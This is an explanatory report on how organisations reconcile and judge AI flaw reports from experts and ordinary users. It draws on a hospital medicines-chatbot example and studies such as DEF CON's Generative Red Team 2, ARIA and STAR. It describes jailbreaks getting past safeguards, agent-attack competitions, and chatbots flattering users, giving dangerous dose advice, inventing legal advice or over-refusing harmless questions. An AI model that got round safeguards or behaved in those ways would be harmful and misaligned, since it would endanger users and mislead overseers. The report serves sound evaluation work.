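The hospital asks every tester to rate problems from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very serious). The three patients who received the double-dose advice rate it 2, 2 and 1, because they noticed something odd and ignored it. The pharmacist and the doctor both rate it 5. The dental patient rates the refusal 5, and the doctor rates it 1.

Both entries average 3, but one describes a problem that could put someone in hospital with a bleed, so the average is useless for deciding which to fix first. The patients rated how much each problem had bothered them, while the professionals rated how much harm it could do.

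It would be better to ask those questions separately. Pharmacists and doctors can rate the likely physical harm if someone follows the answer, and patients can rate how it affected them and say what they would have done next. The dental patient might say he would have stopped taking his tablets without asking anyone. That could raise his risk of a clot, which the doctor's score of 1 wouldn't reflect.

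The FLARE-AI form has separate severity ratings for individual and societal harm, because researchers told Longpre and colleagues that some problems, such as a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, may seem minor for one person but become serious across a society. A hospital could ask separately about harm to one patient and harm across all the chatbot's users.

Separate questions won't remove all the disagreement. *The evaluator effect* found that evaluators also differed in their severity ratings, so at least two clinicians should rate each medical flaw independently. The team also shouldn't treat the number of reports as a measure of severity, because a dangerous flaw may be real even if only one pharmacist reports it. In the study by Jacobsen and colleagues, all four evaluators found 41 per cent of the severe problems, but only one evaluator found another 22 per cent.

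Reporters can also overestimate severity because they don't know about other safeguards. Galea Curmi and Wilde say that their models usually overestimated it, judging by feedback from the software's maintainers, partly because the models had no information about protections outside the code. The hospital's pharmacist may not know that the app displays a warning before any advice about anticoagulants. The developers can lower a rating for a reason like that, but they should record the reason and check that patients read the warning.

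In the example, the two clinicians agree that the double-dose advice is serious and put it at the top of the list. They attach the patient's and the doctor's separate ratings to the disputed refusal instead of giving it one overall score.

### Assigning an owner and telling the testers

Each entry needs one named person responsible for it. The faulty line about missed doses is in the hospital's own instructions, so that flaw goes to the head of the chatbot team. If the bad advice had persisted without the line, the company that supplies the underlying model might have needed to act. The disputed refusal concerns policy rather than software, so it goes to the chief pharmacist.

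Reports from two kinds of testers can easily go to different offices. Patients' complaints might go to customer service and pharmacists' reports to the medication safety team, and then nobody would discover that they describe the same flaw. All reports should therefore go into one queue until the team has matched them. Developers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues wanted clear routes to their separate security, privacy, safety and user support teams, and it makes sense to send reports to those teams after matching.

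Other organisations may have the same flaw. Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard report templates and a central service that sends reports to anyone subscribed to a tag, such as a model's name. If the hospital copied its instructions from a template that other hospitals use, it should warn those hospitals.

After the fix, the team reruns all five original conversations with the patients' wording unchanged. Cattell and colleagues recommend repeating such checks periodically, because a problem fixed in one version can return in a later one. OpenAI turns findings that pass a quality check into automated tests for future models.

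The testers should then hear what happened. FLARE-AI's design lets organisations that receive reports send status updates to the people who submitted them. The pharmacist may want to know which anticoagulants the team tested and how often the advice was wrong. The patients need a plain explanation of the correct advice on missed doses, and they should get it as soon as a pharmacist has confirmed it, without waiting for the developers to finish.

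The hospital can tell the three patients that five people's reports led to the correction and that it now uses the patients' questions to test new versions. It should not tell them that the team closed their reports as duplicates, since they might think nobody had read them. It should tell the dental patient that the doctor thought the refusal was right, explain why, and give him the name of the person deciding what the chatbot should do when the clinic is closed.

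## How much work is reconciliation, and can software do it?

The best-documented case of this work is Generative Red Team 2, a two-day event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. McGregor and colleagues, some of whom judged the findings, report that 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

The participants were people who had come to a hacking conference. The organisers didn't recruit experts and members of the public as separate groups or compare them, so the event shows how much work adjudication takes, but not whether mixing the groups is worthwhile.

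Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests and answers. They had to show that the system fell short of a claim in its model card. To give them plenty to find, the organisers had written claims that no model could meet.

A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged each report on whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour was inconsistent with the documentation. If the panel worked eight hours a day, it had to handle a new report about every five minutes, and many reports came back for a second look.

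### The tools and the help desk

The organisers had only three months to prepare, so they adapted existing software:

- Inspect, from the UK AI Safety Institute, provided a standard format for recording tests.
- Crucible, from the security company Dreadnode, let participants question the model and write their reports. McGregor and colleagues count these as two components, which makes four in total.
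- Bugcrowd, a platform that pays people for finding security flaws, carried messages between the participants and the panel.

Together, these tools logged every prompt and answer, so a participant couldn't show the panel ten failures and hide ninety correct answers. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

The software had no button for marking an answer as safe or unsafe, so participants had to either explain their judgements in free text or use automatic scores, which proved more confusing than useful. McGregor and colleagues consider such a button the most powerful improvement they could make. A hospital could easily put one under each of its chatbot's answers.

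The panel and a group of volunteers also spent much of the event explaining in person what a good report looked like. McGregor and colleagues say the event would not have succeeded without this help. An online exercise would have to replace it with better instructions and published examples of accepted reports, which might also discourage people from submitting flaws that have already been reported.

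### Layered review

McGregor and colleagues compare judging a flaw report to peer review of a small scientific paper. To save time, the panel began with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed them. The panel returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common reason for rejection was that the report gave one example of a kind of failure the developers already knew about.

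A quick check before full review can save time. Suppose, for illustration, that a quick check takes three minutes and a full review takes an hour. Fully reviewing 200 reports would take 200 hours. If all 200 get a quick check and only 50 go on to a full review, the total falls to 60 hours.

The saving depends on the quick check rejecting the right reports. In the hospital example, "Wrong about my Eliquis" would probably have failed the quick check, even though the conversation behind it contained dangerous advice. A hospital could make the quick check safer by having a pharmacist glance at the conversation instead of the patient's description.

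Sending reports back also worked partly because the participants were in the room and could win money. A patient who has already given up an afternoon probably won't collect more evidence at home, so hospital staff would have to collect it.

### Why the rules changed after the first day

Many participants began by submitting single jailbreaks, prompts that got past the model's safeguards. One working attack is enough to prove that ordinary software has a vulnerability, but not that a language model has a systematic flaw.

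For example, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the model card included a promise that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single answer to such a question is consistent with that promise. But suppose a tester writes 20 questions and the model answers four of them. If the model refused 95 per cent of such questions, it would answer four or more out of 20 only about 1.6 per cent of the time. Four answers would therefore be reasonable evidence of a flaw, provided the tester chose the questions before seeing the answers and the questions are typical of those the promise covers.

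During the first day, the panel began offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for demonstrating a systematic failure. The smaller reward kept people interested, but participants could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect it. At the end of the day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required anyone who submitted one to show a more general failure.

McGregor and colleagues describe one participant, a security engineer, who had trouble with each version of the rules. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, encouraged when it began paying for them, and frustrated again when it stopped. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total.

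McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend rewarding small discoveries but limiting how many one person can claim. Changing the rules halfway also made the results harder to analyse, because reports from the first and second days had to meet different standards.

### The policy researcher's finding

Another participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the policy researcher, looked for a use that the model card allowed but shouldn't have. The card's broad wording could be read as supporting legal advice. He showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel then changed the card to exclude legal advice.

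He seems to be Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher who won the prize for best single submission with a finding about legal advice. His account for CSET shows how much effort one good report took. He first asked the model to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This often worked, but he had to read every answer closely to see whether the model had got the law wrong.

He then asked it to summarise laws that didn't exist. Any summary had to be invented, so people without legal training could recognise the failure. He sent in eight such prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The panel told him the report was promising but needed 20 prompts, so he wrote another 12.

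The same trick could save a hospital's pharmacists a lot of reading. A patient could ask the chatbot about a medicine with an invented name, and any answer that gave a dose would clearly be wrong. But this would only test whether the chatbot makes things up. The chatbot might pass every such test and still give dangerous advice about real medicines.

Shea-Blymyer and the security engineer differed in what they were looking for as well as in what they knew, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about policy researchers and security engineers in general. Shea-Blymyer also started with a jailbreak, and says he changed his approach after an organiser explained the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw. This suggests that explaining at the start what counts as a flaw can save both testers and reviewers a day's work.

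### Who could judge the reports?

The panel included people who worked on language models, AI safety, computer security and law, but for some reports its members still had to consult legal experts or look up whether a chemical formula was for something dangerous.

Language was a harder problem. Shea-Blymyer's first successful report involved Japanese and Korean. The panel had difficulty grading languages other than English, so the organisers required English on the second day. That made the panel's work manageable, but participants could no longer find failures that appear only in Japanese. A hospital whose patients speak Polish or Bengali would need reviewers who can read those languages.

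McGregor and colleagues warn that they could probably judge every submission partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. Most of the reports concerned ways round the content filter, so the panel could apply what it learned from one report to the next. A broader group of users would send in more varied reports, and judging them might take highly specialised knowledge. If this is right, a mixed exercise takes more work to judge than one of the same size with a single kind of tester. They had no broader group to compare, so they couldn't say how much more.

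They suggest that an organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. The developers of a general-purpose model can prohibit legal advice and still have a useful product, but a hospital can't prohibit questions about medicines in a medicines chatbot. It has to find pharmacists with time to judge the reports, or delay the launch. If it has no children's pharmacist, it could prohibit questions about children's doses, as long as the chatbot reliably refuses them.

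Many reports also shared a cause. The panel discovered that the organisers had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, so OLMo could still comply. Participants couldn't see this, so they reported each resulting jailbreak separately. If the panel had checked how the two were connected before the event, it might have had far fewer reports to read.

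### Two larger exercises

A year earlier, DEF CON hosted a much bigger public test. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' announcement, says the models came from eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes it as a "jeopardy-style" competition, in which people choose from a board of set challenges.

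In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a month-long competition to attack AI agents, which can take actions such as opening files or buying things. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated situations for $171,800 in prizes.

| | DEF CON 2023 | DEF CON 2024 | Agent competition 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 | Almost 2,000 |
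| What they had to do | Complete a set challenge | Show that the model card was wrong | Cause a specified violation |
| Number submitted | 6,384 | 200 | About 1.8 million attempts |
| Per participant | 2.8 | 0.4 | About 900 |
| Accepted as successful | 2,702 | Not given | Over 62,000 |

The 2023 submission figures come from *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* and give an acceptance rate of 42 per cent, although the slides state 45.39 per cent.

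The amount of material depended much more on the task than on the number of people. Participants can attempt a set challenge many times, and reviewers know in advance what counts as success. In 2024, each participant had to decide what was wrong, collect evidence and argue the case. This produced far fewer submissions, but each one took longer to judge.

The large totals also count successes rather than distinct flaws. If hundreds of people complete the same challenge by exploiting the same weakness, each success adds to the total. A hospital that reported "62,000 failures found" would tell its developers almost nothing about how many things they had to fix.

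Set challenges also direct people away from problems nobody anticipated. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports the argument that public exercises like the one in 2023 bring in more varied perspectives than a professional red team usually has. Participants can contribute less of that variety when the organisers decide in advance what they should look for.

### Obstacles inside organisations

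A good list of flaws does little good if the organisation doesn't want it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who carried out red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed launch.

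Some managers responded by pressuring the testers. On the fifth day, one tester's boss hinted that they should lose to the "blue team", the people defending the system. Another team found that it could interfere with the sensors behind a weather prediction system. The team's leaders were furious and ordered it to stop.

Other organisations looked only for failures that a regulator might punish. An outside expert received a government list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see if a chatbot would repeat them. This made poor use of an expert, since the list already defined what counted as a failure. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

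The testers often had little authority. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted entirely of part-time interns. Patients reporting problems to a hospital's software department would have even less authority.

Ren and colleagues also found experts standing in for users. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot, but the questionnaires they knew from clinics confused or annoyed people when a chatbot delivered them, so the company had to shorten the questionnaires.

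These accounts come from 17 people, all in China, and more than half had under a year's experience in red teaming. We can't tell from them how common the problems are, but none of the problems seems unique to that country. Generative Red Team 2 had some protection against them, because the developer had publicly offered money for flaws and the software logged everything, but the developer's own staff still sat on the panel. A hospital should at least give adjudication to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, and record the reason for every rejection so that an outsider can check it.

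Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for the tools but didn't rely on them. Some called them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

### Can software group similar reports?

Automatic grouping is most advanced in computer security. *SoK* (2026) describes the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and repair software flaws. Each system had to combine its findings into one report per vulnerability.

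Chatbot findings are mostly text, so grouping them usually means comparing language. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an example of how this works. The researchers used a language model to turn each successful single-message attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The researchers measured how close two embeddings, a and b, were by their cosine similarity:

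(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top half multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom half corrects for the lists' overall size. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The researchers linked two attacks if their score was above 0.9 and they had different targets, then treated each connected set as a group.

Finding attacks that people have reused for different purposes is easier than deciding whether two failures are the same flaw. Two customers could ask nearly identical questions about a missed dose of different medicines, when doubling the dose is harmless with one medicine and dangerous with the other. Linking similar reports can also form chains. If report A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even when A and C have little in common.

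A lower threshold would merge more true duplicates but also more reports that should stay apart. The hospital can choose a threshold by testing the tool on its own reports. Suppose two people match a sample by hand and agree on 60 pairs of duplicates. The tool proposes 50 pairs, 40 of which are among the 60. So 80 per cent of its proposed pairs are correct, but it finds only 67 per cent of the duplicates. That would be good enough for suggesting matches to a reviewer, but not for merging reports automatically.

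Comparing the chatbot's answers might work better than comparing the testers' complaints, because the chatbot may have given a pharmacist and a patient almost the same bad advice. I don't know of a test of this, but a hospital could try both methods on the same sample.

Someone still has to check the finished list, since Galea Curmi and Wilde's final check found many repeats that the earlier stages had missed.

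### Can models judge the findings?

The 2025 competition produced too many attempts for a human panel to read. At five minutes each, the 62,000 successful attempts alone would take one person more than 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. AI systems therefore made the first judgements, and human experts from government AI safety institutes were available for appeals.

Appeals are a sensible use of experts' time, but they mainly correct cases where the software wrongly rejects a successful attack, because competitors have a reason to keep quiet when it wrongly accepts a failed one. Before turning the attacks into a permanent test for future models, the researchers filtered them again with a stricter AI judge.

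A hospital would have the opposite problem. If a model wrongly labels a dangerous answer as safe, a patient who believed the answer won't appeal, so somebody has to check a sample of the conversations that the model labeled safe.

Using several models as judges helps with some errors. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score the same answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and used the median as the final score. In all four conversations where an attack succeeded, the three judges agreed that it had.

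The judges disagreed mostly about whether to score a refusal 1 or 2, which depends on whether the model acknowledged the topic or offered an alternative. In several other cases, a single judge would have given a different result from the panel's. The experiment covered only 15 conversations, and each model judged some of its own answers.

It also measured whether the models agreed with each other, not whether they were right. Three models could all approve the same false statement about a medicine. Agreement between models is therefore better evidence about refusals, which anyone can recognise, than about drug interactions. A sensible check would be to have pharmacists judge a sample without seeing the models' scores, then compare their judgements with those scores.

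### What 89 per cent accuracy means

In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system that writes attacks, runs them against a model and detects failures. They report that its detection is 89 per cent accurate. With the same number of prompts, the system found 47 confirmed flaws and human experts found 12.

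Giving people and software the same number of prompts is a poor way to compare them, because software can send thousands cheaply, while a person can think for ten minutes about one. The comparison doesn't show which finds more per hour or per pound. The system also looked for problems such as leaking data or misusing tools, which are very different from bad medical or legal advice.

Even if a model were equally accurate at judging medical conversations, its usefulness would depend on how rare the failures were. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 conversations, 100 of them dangerous, and a model that correctly classifies 89 per cent of the dangerous ones and 89 per cent of the safe ones.

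| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Safe | 209 | 1,691 | 1,900 |
| Total | 298 | 1,702 | 2,000 |

Only 30 per cent of the flagged conversations are dangerous, so a pharmacist still has to read all of them. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours, compared with 167 hours for the full set, but she would miss 11 dangerous conversations that were not flagged.

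If she reads a random 200 of the 1,702 conversations that the model passed, which takes another 17 hours, there is still about a one-in-four chance that she sees none of the 11. She would do better to start with conversations about high-risk medicines such as anticoagulants, whether or not the model passed them.

Model judges can make many more errors when the cases are difficult. In one part of Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, more than half of the reports that models had rejected were correct. This figure can't be compared directly with the 89 per cent because it covers only rejected reports, but it suggests that a model's rejections need checking as much as its acceptances.

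### From weeks to hours?

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) make the boldest claim about saving time, saying their tool reduces weeks of red teaming to hours. An operator describes in ordinary language what to test, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the answers and writes up the findings. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, which sells the software and supplied the Crucible interface at DEF CON.

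In their demonstration, the tool made 674 attacks on one of Meta's models in about three hours. They didn't have a team of experts do the same job, so the demonstration can't confirm how long experts would have taken. They also say the demonstration used a limited set of attacks and that a full assessment would take days.

Most of the time saved is in setting up and running attacks. Reconciliation may take longer, because there are more findings to reconcile. The tool reported 573 findings from 68 goals, more than eight per goal on average, and some presumably describe the same weakness. It counted only 421 attacks as even partly successful, so at least 152 findings came from attacks that the model had refused.

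Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judges can invent things, overstate severity or misclassify an answer. Their software lets a person correct each judgement and then updates the totals. This is useful, but the three hours don't include the time a specialist would need to read 573 findings. At five minutes each, that would take about another 48 hours.

Anyone buying such a tool should ask how long it takes to get from the first prompt to a list that a specialist has checked. A hospital could find out by running the tool on 200 old conversations that its pharmacists have already judged, and timing the pharmacists as they correct the results.

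Testers can also use language models to write reports. This could create the same problem as the $50 bounties at DEF CON, where people produced low-effort submissions faster than the panel could usefully judge them. Banning language models would be unfair to patients who find writing difficult. The hospital could instead require every report to cite a conversation in the hospital's logs, and limit how many reports each person can submit before a reviewer has read their first few.

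## What happens when experts and ordinary users disagree?

Suppose a patient tells the hospital's chatbot that she takes methadone and asks if she can also take a sleeping tablet from the supermarket. The chatbot replies that "people with a history of drug abuse" should speak to their clinic first. A pharmacist marks this as a good answer because the two medicines together can slow breathing. The patient marks it as a failure because she takes methadone for cancer pain and finds the reply humiliating.

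The pharmacist has answered a question of fact, whether the combination could be dangerous, and the patient has described an experience. Both are right, which the hospital would miss if it counted them as one vote for the answer and one against. Neither has said whether the reply breaks the hospital's rules for the chatbot, which is a question about a standard.

### Who has authority over each question?

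Evidence settles questions of fact, and a pharmacist is usually the best person to find and interpret evidence about medicines. But the patient is the authority on some facts. Only she knew why she was taking methadone, and the chatbot had guessed wrong.

Whoever set a standard should settle questions about it. In ARIA, which tested a television guide, a meal planner and a travel planner, NIST set the standard. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* lists the criteria for a violation and the scheme for labelling conversations among the things NIST would supply. Similarly, if the hospital's rules forbid the chatbot from assuming a diagnosis, the methadone reply breaks them, however good the pharmacist thinks it is. If the rules don't cover this, she and the patient are disagreeing about what the rule should be, and their disagreement should go to the person responsible for the policy, as the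 dental patient's complaint about the refusal did.

The patient is the authority on her own experience, so the pharmacist can't say that the patient didn't mind the reply, even if she wouldn't have minded it herself. The hospital still has to decide what to do about the reply, and the patient isn't the only person with a say in that decision.

Judging whether an answer is misleading takes both patients, who know what they understood from it, and a pharmacist, who knows whether that understanding is correct. The hospital can test an answer by showing it to 20 patients and asking each what they would do next. If eight would take the sleeping tablet that night, the answer is misleading, even if every pharmacist finds it clear.

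### How ARIA's annotators judged the rules

ARIA's pilot suggests that applying a written standard is harder than it sounds. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot's official report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations and produced 1,582 annotations (NIST, 2025). Four of the seven did the risk assessment, which accounts for 964 annotations.

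NIST calls the annotators' judgements "expert", but their training was in ARIA. In the slides *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei describes how annotators learn about the programme, apply the labelling scheme, and then give feedback and go through calibration. A second reviewer checks their work. The annotators are therefore experts on the standard and can't be treated as equivalent to a hospital's pharmacists.

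One question asked whether the application had violated its guardrail, the rule about what it may and may not tell the user.

| Answer | Before calibration | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| Not reached, because of an earlier answer | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

The two columns in this table may not count the same thing, so we can't conclude from them that calibration removed three-quarters of the violations. The first column adds up to 964, so it counts annotations, and several annotators could have labelled the same conversation. The calibrated table has no stated unit, and its total of 267 matches neither the 964 annotations nor the 508 conversations.

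The tables can't show whether calibration made the annotators more lenient, even when the answers are compared as percentages. "Yes" makes up 18 per cent of the calibrated answers. Before calibration, it made up 19 per cent of all the risk annotations, but 29 per cent of the definite yes-or-no answers. Calibration changed almost nothing if the 19 per cent figure is the right comparison, but made the annotators much more lenient if the 29 per cent figure is.

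The 111 answers of "unable to determine" are easier to interpret. They made up 15 per cent of the annotations where the question came up, so trained people with written criteria often could not decide. Sometimes they may have lacked a fact. In one of NIST's scripts, the user asks about the sitcom *Friends* without spoilers beyond episode 22 of the fourth season, then asks about Chandler's love interests. Chandler and Monica get together at the end of that season, so naming Monica is a spoiler. An annotator who had never seen the series might know the rule and still miss the violation.

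The hospital's annotators would have the same difficulty with medicines. They should be able to answer "unable to determine" and say what they would need to know, so that the question can go to a pharmacist.

### How ARIA combined annotators and users

NIST also used a measurement tree to combine the annotators' labels with the testers' questionnaire answers. This is a branching diagram with the individual answers at the bottom, and each higher level summarises the one below it. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and gives the scores for three combinations of application and task. Its authors work for or with NIST, so it isn't an independent check. The answers came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and annotators labelled 196 of the sessions.

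All scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk:

| | A: travel planner | B: television guide | C: meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
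| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The table's scores can only be compared within a column. NIST warns that comparing columns isn't meaningful because each is a different application doing a different task. The scores also don't account for uncertainty, so they can't show that the travel planner is safer than the television guide.

The calculation has two steps. First, each kind of testing gets the average of its annotator and user scores. For the television guide's field test, that is

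(3.58 + 5.00) ÷ 2 = 4.29

The overall score is then the highest of the three results for scripted tests, red teaming and field testing. Greenberg and colleagues confirm both steps. NIST had already used them in a made-up example on its slides, where a field-testing score of 0.454 had no effect on the overall score because red teaming scored 0.838.

Averaging the two groups' scores hides their disagreement. A score of 4.29 could mean that both groups were mildly concerned, or that one saw no risk and the other gave 8.58. Taking the highest result afterwards can't recover a high rating that averaging has lowered, and it can exclude one group from the overall score. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from scripted tests, which had no user ratings, so its users' low score of 2.03 didn't affect the overall score.

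Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for that gap. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may have struggled with scripted questions, or the scripts may not have resembled real use. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the overall score doesn't show which one applies.

### Did the users really see more risk?

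Whether users were more worried than annotators about the television guide depends on how their answers are summarised. The published scores suggest they were, but those scores are consistent with using the mean of the annotators' seven questions and the median, or middle value, of the users' five. If both groups' scores were means, users would appear slightly less worried than annotators, at 3.33 against 3.58. If both were medians, users would appear more worried, at 5.00 against 3.26.

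Using a mean for the users would also lower the combined field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46. The overall score would then come from red teaming, at 3.55.

The two groups also answered different questions. Two of the questions are close enough to compare:

| Field testing | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| User dissatisfied, according to annotators | 1.14 | 3.06 | 1.79 |
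| User dissatisfied, according to users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Guardrail violated, according to annotators | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |
| Spoilers, unsuitable food or false travel information, according to users | 3.33 | 0.0 | 3.33 |

The annotators estimated dissatisfaction from a transcript, while the users rated their own sessions. Their scores were close for two of the applications but differed considerably for the television guide. Users don't always tell a chatbot that it has disappointed them, and annotators can see only what users typed. With only 19 users, this is weak evidence, but it supports asking users about their experience instead of having someone else infer it.

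The score of 5.00 may also sound worse than it was. Users rated satisfaction from 1 to 7, and the middle answer converts to 5.00 on a scale of 0 to 10, so the television guide's users were probably lukewarm rather than angry.

The scores of 3.26 and 0.0 seem to contradict each other. The annotators recorded guardrail violations, but the users gave the best possible answer when asked if the application had revealed spoilers. The users may have missed the spoilers, since the instructions suggested asking about programmes they had never seen. Someone who doesn't know how a story ends may not realise that an answer gives it away.

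Both groups could also have been right, because withholding permitted information counts as a violation too. If the guide refused harmless questions out of caution, annotators would mark a violation and users would report no spoilers. Users would also rate the answers as unhelpful and incomplete, and their scores on both those questions were 5.00. Only the transcripts could show which explanation is correct.

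NIST matched the annotators' questions to the users' questions after testing ended, and says it plans to do this during the design stage in future. A hospital should also match its questions at the design stage. It could ask both groups "Did the chatbot refuse something it should have answered?" and "Did it say anything it shouldn't have?", and ask only the patients how the conversation made them feel. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, so other organisations may soon face the same choices.

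### When a safety expert and a crowd disagree

*DICES Dataset* (2023), an older study by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, compared experts with a crowd much more directly. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, of different ages and ethnic groups, to judge the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same answer, which left 104 judgements of each conversation. An in-house safety expert also judged each one, and a pool of five experts checked the result.

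The expert disagreed with the majority of the crowd in 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent, or about 105 conversations, the expert judged the chatbot's reply unsafe and the crowd judged it safe. The reverse happened in 4 per cent, or about 14.

The crowd was more lenient, even though each rater answered 16 questions about possible problems in a conversation and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe".

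This doesn't prove that the crowd missed danger. The experts wrote the rating guidelines, and the questions covered political topics and brand promotion as well as harmful advice. A member of the public may see nothing unsafe in a chatbot that recommends a brand of trainers, while someone who enforces a company's policy has to object. The 34 per cent figure combines disputes about facts, standards and values.

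The majority verdict also hides how divided the crowd was. If 54 raters call a conversation safe and 50 call it unsafe, it gets the same verdict as one that all 104 call safe. Aroyo and colleagues therefore published every rating with details of the rater's background, so other researchers can see who disagreed and try different ways of combining the ratings.

### Matching the judge to the harm

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to choose the right judge before any disagreement arose. They had 225 people attack one of Google's language models in 8,360 conversations in January 2024. Medical professionals judged the conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers judged those about matters of public interest. For hate speech and stereotypes, the researchers treated personal experience as a kind of expertise, so the judges were usually members of the group that the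 conversation had targeted.

To test this, they also had people outside the targeted group judge some of the conversations. Members of the group said the model had broken a rule in 45 per cent of cases, and outsiders in 39 per cent. (The paper's text gives 30 per cent for outsiders, but its table gives 39, which is closer to the 41 per cent it reports for them on each rule.) The rates were 50 and 41 per cent for hate speech, and 44 and 41 per cent for stereotypes, where the difference could easily be due to chance.

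The differences in what people noticed may matter more than these modest gaps. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they more readily accepted a disclaimer as proof that the answer was fine. The methadone reply contains something like an indirect reference, since it never directly says that the patient abused drugs.

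Group members were not measurably better than outsiders at provoking failures in the model, but personal experience did help people recognise some failures.

Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave and explained a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings and explanations. They say that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side.

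A hospital could copy this with two changes. In *STAR*, a judge who thinks a rule was probably broken and one who thinks it probably wasn't are only one point apart, so their disagreement never goes to an arbitrator. If the case involves a dangerous medicine, it should. The arbitrators also had the same kind of expertise as the judges. The method can settle an argument between two doctors, but nobody has tested it on one between a doctor and a patient. For that, I would use two arbitrators, one from each group, and ask them first to agree on which question is in dispute.

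Weidinger and colleagues based their praise of arbitration on reading examples. They didn't measure whether it produced better decisions than a vote would have.

### Mistake or difference of opinion?

Some disagreements come from carelessness or misunderstood instructions. In the *STAR* exercise, judges disagreed about whether a fictional story could break the rule on stereotypes, and about whether the model was to blame if the user had tricked it. Clearer instructions could have settled both points.

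The organisers can check whether a disagreement is more than a mistake by asking the same people again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) separates agreement between different annotators from the consistency of one annotator over time. If annotators disagree with each other but each gives the same answer later, they probably hold different and possibly equally valid views. If they change their own answers, the problem is more likely to be carelessness or an unclear question. The hospital could repeat ten conversations in a second session two weeks later, without telling anyone which ten.

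This only works for standards and experience. A patient may consistently believe that she should double a missed dose and still be wrong. People can also change their minds for good reasons, such as when public events make them think differently about harassment or racism.

Organisers should be careful about how they measure agreement, because red-team results are often unbalanced, with most answers acceptable. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, discusses how such imbalance affects them. Suppose a pharmacist and a patient each read 100 answers and reject five, with no overlap. They both accept the other 90, so their agreement is 90 per cent, even though they don't agree on any of the failures.

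Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

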